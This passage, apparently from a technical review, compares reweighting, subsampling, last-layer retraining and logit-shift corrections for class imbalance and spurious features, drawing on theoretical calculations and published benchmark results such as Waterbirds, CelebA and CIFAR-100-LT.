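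Weights also move the boundary, but they add noise to the direction. Both classes are equally noisy in this model, so each example is equally informative about the direction, and counting a rare example seven times also multiplies its noise by seven. Subsampling adds more noise because it discards 600 of the 1000 examples. Subsampling lowers the rare class's error by only 0.3 points and makes the common class's error more than five times as large.

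For equal errors, weighting is equivalent to having $4p(1-p)n$ balanced examples, and subsampling is equivalent to having $2pn$. The number for weighting is always larger when one class is rarer, and almost twice as large when that class is very rare.

The equal-error weight is only slightly better than the usual one here. Stromberg and colleagues write that it "strongly outperforms" the usual weight in a simulation with these settings, but by their equations the worst-class error is 5.5% with the equal-error weight and 5.7% with the usual one. A weight of 5.5 already brings the rare class to 5.5% and leaves the common class at 4.8%. The average of the two class errors is 5.5% both for plain fitting and for a weight of 7, so the larger weight shifts errors between the classes without lowering the average.

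In practice, the correct intercept is unknown and must be estimated from examples. In the theory's limit, a tiny fraction of the examples is enough to locate the boundary exactly. But with 20 examples, including one or two from the rare class, choosing an intercept is unreliable too. Overfitting distorts the training logits more for the rare class, so choosing the intercept requires examples that the refit has not used.

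The advantage of an unweighted direction also depends on the two classes being equally noisy. Obuchi and Tanaka (2024), in *When resampling/reweighting improves feature learning in imbalanced classification*, studied the same kind of model with many losses. They found that equal weights give the most accurate direction, however rare one class is, if the variances are equal and the boundary is fixed halfway between the class means. Their derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous, but the results closely matched simulations with 400 features.

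When the variances differed, equal weights were no longer best. With the boundary halfway between the means, it was better to give more weight to the less noisy class, which is not necessarily the rare one, because its examples provide more information about the direction. Obuchi and Tanaka suggest that neural collapse could make the variances nearly equal in real networks, but Hill and colleagues found no such collapse on the standard benchmarks for spurious features.

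### When the direction has to change

Stromberg and colleagues' model has no spurious feature, so a correction never has to change the layer's direction. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, use a version with a core part, whose mean depends on the label $y$, and a separate spurious part, whose mean depends on the attribute $a$.

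The equations for squared loss extend to this version. Suppose the classes are equally common, $y$ and $a$ agree in 95% of the examples, and both parts have a signal strength of 2. With 2000 examples and 100 features, $D$ is 0.05. The minority groups have 100 examples in total, so the usual group weight is 19 and the equal-error weight is $(1900-50)/(100-50) = 37$. Again as a calculation, the errors are:

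| | Error, minority groups | Error, majority groups |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fitting | 20.0% | 0.5% |
| Groups weighted, 19 | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| Groups weighted, 37 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Groups subsampled | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Post-hoc group shift, attribute known | 4.3% | 4.3% |

As before, no intercept shift can help both minority groups. Group weights reduce the minority error by more than three quarters, which far outweighs the noise they add. Even subsampling reduces it by more than half. The usual weight does slightly better than the larger one on both majority and minority groups, so a formula that equalises errors doesn't necessarily give the best worst-group accuracy.

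The group shift has the lowest minority error because, like the intercept shift, it keeps the less noisy plain fit. But it requires the true attribute of every new input and a constant matched to the scale of the logits.

### Averaging many balanced subsets

These calculations make the subsampling in DFR look worse than it is, because they use a single random subset, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues average over ten. In *A replica analysis of under-bagging*, Takahashi (2024) analysed this kind of averaging for a linear classifier with an L2 penalty and two classes of unequal size.

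With one balanced subset, extra examples of the common class hardly improved performance, because subsampling discards them. With averaging over many subsets, performance kept improving as the common class grew while the rare class stayed the same size, because averaging reduces the noise from the common class. The L2 penalty alone did not provide this benefit.

Carefully tuned loss weights performed almost as well as averaging and require only one fit. The usual inverse-frequency weights performed worse, and their performance fell quickly as the common class grew. Averaging needed no comparable tuning, which is a practical reason to keep DFR's repeated subsets when there are too few examples to tune the weights.

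Another option is to both subsample the common class and oversample the rare one. In *Restoring balance*, Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues (2024) derived exact error curves for linear support vector machines, which seek wide margins, and found that this combination improved performance.

### A bound that covers weights and shifts together

The Gaussian results are precise but depend on a simple model. *A Unified Generalization Analysis of Re-Weighting and Logit-Adjustment for Imbalanced Learning* (2023) instead derives an upper limit on the class-balanced loss for a finite training set, without assuming normal distributions. It covers the vector-scaling loss, with its weights $\omega_y$, shifts $\iota_y$ and factors $\Delta_y$. With $K$ classes, the bound has the form

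$$L_{\text{balanced}} \lesssim \frac{1}{K\pi_{\min}}\left[\hat L + \frac{c}{\sqrt n} + C_n \sum_y \omega_y\,\tilde\Delta_y\,\sqrt{\pi_y}\,(1-q_y)\right].$$

Here $\hat L$ is the training loss, $\pi_{\min}$ is the share of the rarest class and $c$ is a constant. The term $C_n$ measures how flexible the model is and shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The number $q_y$ is roughly the lowest probability that the adjusted logits give to the correct label among the training examples of class $y$.

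The proof has two main steps. The first uses the fact that a class-balanced average gives each class at most $1/(K\pi_{\min})$ times its share of the training data, which produces the factor in front. The second limits how quickly the loss can change when the logits change. Earlier proofs used one limit for all classes, which hid the effect of class-dependent corrections, but the new proof uses a separate limit for each class. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the worst-fitted example of a class, then $1-q_y$ is 0.1, and that class adds little to the sum.

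A weight multiplies a class's whole contribution to the bound, while a shift changes $q_y$, so the paper concludes that weights and additive shifts are compatible. Combining a full weight with a full shift is still unsafe, because it corrects twice when data are unlimited. The bound doesn't rule out this error because it applies to the modified loss, which can be low even when the classifier's boundary is in the wrong place.

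The paper also concludes that weights conflict with multiplicative factors, because weights are larger for rare classes and factors are smaller. But the bound does not contain $\Delta_y$ alone. It contains

$$\tilde\Delta_y = \sqrt{\Delta_y^2 + \Bigl(\sum_{j\ne y}\Delta_j\Bigr)^2},$$

which is the same for both classes when there are two. With three classes and factors of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, it is 1.25, 1.35 and 1.52, so it is largest for the rarest class. The formula therefore does not support the stated explanation. A more likely cause is the effect that Kini and colleagues described, in which a small factor acts like a small weight early in training.

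The experiments show a conflict on some datasets, but they train whole networks and apply the weights only after 160 epochs. The next table gives class-balanced accuracy when the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. LDAM is a loss that uses additive shifts to require wider margins for rare classes.

| | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.5% | 38.3% |
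| Cross-entropy, late weights | 75.8% | 40.8% |
| LDAM | 73.8% | 39.9% |
| LDAM, late weights | 77.7% | 42.7% |
| Vector-scaling loss | 78.8% | 41.8% |
| Vector-scaling loss, late weights | 80.1% | 41.3% |
| The same, without factors once weights begin | 80.8% | 43.0% |

Applying weights late in training improved LDAM on both datasets. It lowered the accuracy of the vector-scaling loss by 0.1 to 2.2 points on six of eight versions of CIFAR. Removing the factors when the weights began gave better results than either alternative on all eight.

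The late start matters because large weights can keep a network from learning the common classes well. In published ImageNet-LT results that the paper lists, using class weights throughout training gave 33.2% accuracy, compared with 44.4% for plain cross-entropy. Last-layer retraining also delays the balancing, but it keeps the features frozen during that step.

Such a bound can't be used to choose between weights of 4 and 7, since it leaves out constants and only limits how bad the result can be. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) proves a different kind of guarantee, which limits the excess class-balanced error of a classifier whose training objective is close to its best possible value. For generalised versions of the logit-adjusted loss, the limit grows at least as fast as $1/\pi_{\min}$, while for generalised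 class-weighted losses it grows as $1/\sqrt{\pi_{\min}}$. If the rarest class makes up 1% of the data, these factors are 100 and 10. The guarantee for logit adjustment requires that the model's scores have no upper limit, while the one for weighting also covers models with bounded scores. These results favour weighting in the worst case, but a looser guarantee does not imply a larger error on a particular dataset, and the shift did better in the Gaussian example above.

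## Which does better when the two are compared directly?

Which method does better depends mainly on how much the shift can vary from one input to another. Using one shift per class did much worse than retraining the last layer on balanced groups. Using a separate shift for each value of the spurious attribute did about as well as group weights. Group shifts inside the training loss beat fixed weights in the few experiments that tried both. Few of these experiments tuned both methods equally.

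### Two corrections for the same networks

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, proposed both retraining the last layer and shifting the logits a year before DFR appeared. They asked whether networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly do badly on rare groups because of their features or their last layer.

Two observations pointed to the last layer. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, the groups formed fairly distinct clusters. The logits also differed between groups by a consistent shift. The first observation suggests refitting the last layer, for example after subsampling the large groups. The second suggests leaving the layer alone and moving the threshold:

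$$\text{predict class 1 if}\quad f_1(x) - f_0(x) > t_{a(x)} ,$$

with one threshold $t_a$ for each attribute value, chosen on validation data.

Menon, Rawat and Kumar found these corrections competitive with methods that change the training. Larger models could also do better on their worst group after correction, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had found that larger models did worse when trained with group weights.

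On Waterbirds, the threshold rule has only two numbers to choose, but applying it requires knowing whether each new photograph shows land or water. Refitting the last layer requires background labels only for the images used in the refit.

### One tuned shift per class

Shifting logits by class doesn't require knowing the spurious attribute at test time. Seo and Han (2025), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, multiplied each class's score by a constant. When the scores are probabilities, this is the same as adding the logarithm of the constant to the class's logit. They chose the constants that gave the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.

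They compared the shifted ERM networks with whole networks trained with class weights or group weights, and then tuned a shift for the weighted networks too. CivilComments here is the version with eight identities, and a dash marks a result they did not report.

| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments | FMOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 34.5% | 76.3% | 54.5% | 34.5% |
| ERM, class shift | 82.8% | 81.6% | 65.5% | 35.7% |
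| Class weights | 70.6% | 76.1% | – | – |
| Class weights, class shift | 82.7% | 79.4% | – | – |
| Group weights | 88.6% | 86.1% | 64.7% | 31.4% |
| Group weights, class shift | 90.0% | 89.3% | 66.0% | 35.5% |

On CelebA, the class shift beat class weights by 12 points in worst-group accuracy. That comparison is uneven because the shift was tuned, while the weights were fixed at the inverse class frequencies. With a tuned shift on both networks, they scored 82.8% and 82.7%, so class weights contributed nothing that a shift could not provide. Seo and Han describe class reweighting as a single point on the curve that an ERM network traces as the shift varies. They add that trying many weights would reach other good points, but would require training a new network for each.

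Group weights improve results beyond what shifting the logits achieves on the two image datasets with a strong spurious feature. With tuned shifts applied to both, the group-weighted networks beat ERM by 7.2 points on CelebA and 7.7 on Waterbirds. On CivilComments and FMOW, the difference was at most half a point.

The shift also lowers mean accuracy when its constants are chosen for the worst group. On CelebA, mean accuracy fell from 95.5% to 92.2%, close to the group-weighted network's 92.9%. The paper's main results list the best worst-group accuracy beside the best mean accuracy, but the two come from different constants.

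### A class shift against a refitted last layer

Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, applied a class shift and DFR to the same ERM networks. Both methods had group labels for the validation set. The shifted classifier predicts

$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_y \left[f_y(x) + \log\frac{g_y}{\pi_y}\right],$$

where $\pi_y$ is the class frequency in training and the numbers $g_y$ add up to one. If all $g_y$ are equal, this is ordinary post-hoc logit adjustment. The general method gives a larger $g_y$ to classes with a high validation loss, within a limit on how far the $g_y$ may move from their target values. With only two classes, the shift reduces to one constant, which Wei and colleagues tuned directly.

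On Waterbirds, the class shift raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 77.1%, while DFR raised it to 92.0%. Adding a class shift to the DFR classifier did not change this. DFR's 15-point lead is the clearest evidence that the last layer's weights must change, not only its intercept. However, DFR lowered mean accuracy to 93.2%, while the class shift hardly affected it (98.0%, compared with 98.1% for ERM).

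The class shift helped much more on CelebA, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 44.9% to 79.4%. Group DRO reached 88.2% in the same experiments, and DFR reached 88.3% in the original tests by Kirichenko and colleagues. The class shift also lowered mean accuracy from 95.3% to 90.7%, so it did not preserve mean accuracy better than DFR on this dataset.

### Shifts that depend on the attribute

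Seo and Han also tried a shift that varies between images without using attribute labels at test time. They grouped the validation images into 20 clusters by their features, tuned the constants separately for each cluster, and gave each test image the constants of the nearest cluster. If a cluster contains mostly birds on water, its constants act much like a threshold for water backgrounds.

This raised the worst-group accuracy of ERM networks to 87.2% on CelebA and 89.3% on Waterbirds. Group weights without a shift gave 88.6% on CelebA and 86.1% on Waterbirds. But the cluster version needs more validation data. With 1% of CelebA's validation set, or about 200 images, a single class shift averaged 79.2% and the cluster version 60.4%. Both varied by more than ten points between runs.

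They then fitted separate constants for each attribute value, which amounts to the threshold rule of Menon, Rawat and Kumar. A second classifier predicted the attribute of each test image. Worst-group accuracy was 88.5% on CelebA and 89.3% on Waterbirds, so the shift matched group weights on CelebA and beat them by about three points on Waterbirds.

The gender guesses did not have to be very accurate. When they came from a classifier trained on the gender labels of about 160 CelebA portraits, which was right 92.6% of the time, worst-group accuracy was still 88.4%. Training this classifier on gender rather than hair colour reduces the risk of removing evidence about the label.

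### Logit correction: a biased network supplies the shift

The logit correction method of Liu and colleagues puts a group shift inside the loss without needing attribute labels for the training data. It trains two whole networks side by side:

1. The first network learns from a loss that favours easy examples, $(1 - p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. The gradient is $p^q$ times that of cross-entropy. With $q = 0.7$, an example with $p = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its usual gradient, but one with $p = 0.1$ keeps only 20%. The network therefore relies on the spurious feature and learns little from the exceptions.
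2. Its prediction serves as a guess at the attribute. If it calls a landbird a waterbird, the background is probably water.
3. A running average of its probabilities over the training batches gives an estimate of each group's frequency $P(y, a)$.
4. The second network trains with $\log P(y, a)$ added to its logits, using the guessed attribute.

Only the second network is needed after training, and it predicts without a shift, so new images need neither an attribute label nor a guess at one. But for a network that already exists, logit correction takes far more compute than refitting the last layer or choosing a threshold, because it requires training two networks.

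The full method also mixes an image from a presumed minority group with a majority image of the same class. It gives the minority image at least half the weight and mixes their estimated group frequencies in the same proportion.

The next table compares it with two methods that infer which examples need more weight. Learning from Failure also trains a biased network alongside the main one, and weights each example by how hard it is for the biased network relative to the main one. Just Train Twice trains an ERM network first, then gives extra weight to the examples it misclassifies. In bFFHQ, a dataset of face photographs, the task is to tell young people from old ones, and gender is the spurious attribute. Most of the women are young and most of the men are old, with exceptions at a ratio of 0.5%. The bFFHQ column gives accuracy on those exceptions, and the other columns give worst-group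 accuracy.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | bFFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.9% | 46.9% | 58.6% | 56.7% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 58.3% | 62.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 85.8% | 81.5% | 69.3% | 65.3% |
| Logit correction, with blending | 90.5% | 88.1% | 70.3% | 70.0% |
| Group DRO, true groups | 91.4% | 88.9% | – | – |

Logit correction came within a point of Group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA. The ERM, Just Train Twice and Group DRO figures for the first three datasets come from an earlier paper, so small differences on those datasets mean little.

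How well the method works depends on how biased the first network is. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.2% with $q = 0.1$, which is close to ordinary cross-entropy, and 90.7% with $q = 0.8$.

Comparing the shift with weights requires leaving out blending. Without blending, logit correction reached 66.5% on bFFHQ, compared with 62.2% for Learning from Failure. Liu and colleagues say the two methods then differ only in whether they use a shift or weights. But Learning from Failure weights examples by their relative difficulty, not by inverse group frequency, so its weights don't make the same correction as the shifts. Just Train Twice also uses weights and reached 65.3%, which is within one standard deviation (2.5 points) of logit correction's result. The shift's advantage over reweighting in general is therefore small on this dataset.

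### The same groups, weighted or shifted

A closer comparison uses Corrupted CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small images. Most images in a class share a corruption specific to that class, such as a type of noise, but 5% of the images don't follow this pattern. Liu and colleagues first trained only a last layer on the frozen features of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. They then trained the whole network, giving both methods the true groups.

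| Group-balanced accuracy | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 20.8% | 39.5% |
| Group weights | 23.8% | 42.1% |
| Group shift inside the loss | 30.2% | 54.3% |

The logit shift beat reweighting by 6 points when only the last layer was trained and by 12 when the whole network was. These margins are large, but Liu and colleagues report no search over the size of the weights. In their main results on the same data, Group DRO did better than the shift, reaching 57.3%. Group DRO also reweights the groups, so the weakness may lie in using fixed inverse-frequency weights.

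Liu and colleagues attribute the result to loss weights losing their effect on separable data. This can't be the whole explanation, because additive shifts also lose their effect in the same limit. In addition, a linear layer with 512 features probably can't separate roughly 50,000 images in ten classes.

The number of groups may be another reason the shift does better. Ten classes and ten corruptions make 100 groups, 90 of which are minority groups. Equal group weights therefore put 90% of the total weight on about 5% of the images, which makes the fit very noisy. The shift leaves every image with its normal weight. Waterbirds has only four groups, so the shift may have less of an advantage there.

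Zhu, Cui and colleagues also found that the group shift did better on frozen CLIP features. With the ResNet-50 encoder, their shifted linear layer scored 11 points higher than DFR on Waterbirds, even with inferred groups. But the shift could use the whole training set, while DFR fits its layer on a small balanced set, so part of the gap comes from the amount of data.

Tsirigotis and colleagues tested unsupervised logit adjustment on data with missing groups. The method gets its guess from a linear classifier on features that another network learned without labels. It doesn't use group labels, even to choose its settings.

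### Rare classes on CIFAR-100-LT

For rare classes, refitting and shifting perform nearly equally well. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2023) lists results for class-balanced refitting and for loss weights applied late in training. Wei and colleagues tested both kinds of logit adjustment on the same dataset. All these results are for a 100-fold class imbalance and a class-balanced test set.

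| CIFAR-100-LT | Ordinary training | After correction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class weights, late in training | 38.3% | 41.5% | 3.2 |
| Last layer refitted, classes balanced | 38.3% | 42.3% | 4.0 |
| Shift inside the loss | 38.0% | 43.0% | 5.1 |
| Post-hoc shift | 38.0% | 43.7% | 5.7 |

Shifting the logits gained one or two points more than refitting the last layer, but this isn't a controlled comparison. The two papers used different networks, and the results for the shifts varied by about a point between runs. Wei and colleagues also used 5,000 class-balanced images to choose their settings. They did not refit a last layer on those images, which would have been the natural comparison.

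Their results also show how much training details can matter. On CIFAR-10-LT with the same imbalance, they report 35.6% for Balanced Softmax, which is the logit-adjusted loss at its standard strength, and 77.5% for the loss listed as logit adjustment. A difference in strength is unlikely to explain the 42-point gap, so the Balanced Softmax runs probably failed.

Average accuracy can also hide large differences between classes. On CIFAR-100-LT, the standard post-hoc shift averaged 43.7% accuracy but scored only 3.4% on its worst class. When Wei and colleagues tuned the shift to improve accuracy on the worst classes, worst-class accuracy rose to 8.6% and the average fell to 43.2%.

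Balancing the classes throughout training gave much worse results than balancing them only for the last layer. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, class-balanced sampling from the start lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT from 39.1% to 34.1%. Accuracy fell even on the rarest classes, from 8.8% to 6.2%. On handwritten digits with rare classes, however, the same sampling raised accuracy from 65.8% to 90.8%.

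Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to backgrounds. A rare class has few images and so few backgrounds. Balanced sampling repeats those images, which teaches the network to associate their backgrounds with the class. To test this, they coloured the digits, giving each rare class a single colour and each common class a random mix of ten. Balanced sampling did worse than ordinary training on both rare and common classes. Correcting class frequencies can therefore strengthen the network's reliance on a spurious feature. Shifting the logits by class after training avoids this problem because it doesn't change what the network has learned.

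Pasting backgrounds from common classes onto images of rare ones raised the accuracy of balanced sampling on CIFAR-100-LT to 45.8%. That is higher than any result in the table above, but much of the gain comes from the new images rather than the sampling.

### The comparisons side by side

| Methods compared | Experiment | Better result | Was tuning equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class shift and DFR | Wei and colleagues: Waterbirds, same ERM networks | DFR, 92.0% to 77.1% | Roughly: both used validation group labels |
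| Class shift and class weights | Seo and Han: CelebA, whole networks | Shift, 82.8% to 70.6%; no difference once both had a tuned shift | Only in the second case |
| Class shift and group weights | Seo and Han: CelebA and Waterbirds | Group weights, 88.6% to 82.8% and 86.1% to 81.6% | No: only the shift was tuned |
| Shift by guessed attribute and group weights | The same two datasets and networks | Level on CelebA; shift on Waterbirds, 89.3% to 86.1% | No: only the shift was tuned |
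| Group shift in the loss and difficulty-based weights | Liu and colleagues: bFFHQ, whole networks, guessed attribute | Shift, 66.5% to 62.2% | Unclear: the weights were not based on group frequency |
| Group shift in the loss and group weights | Liu and colleagues: Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Shift, 30.2% to 23.8% (last layer) and 54.3% to 42.1% (whole network) | No search over the weights reported |
| Group shift in the loss and DFR | Zhu, Cui and colleagues: Waterbirds, frozen CLIP features, inferred groups | Shift, 84.3% to 73.2% | No: DFR fitted its layer on less data |
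| Class shift and class-balanced refit | CIFAR-100-LT, two separate papers | Shift, by a gain of 5.1 to 5.7 points against 4.0 | No: different networks and settings |
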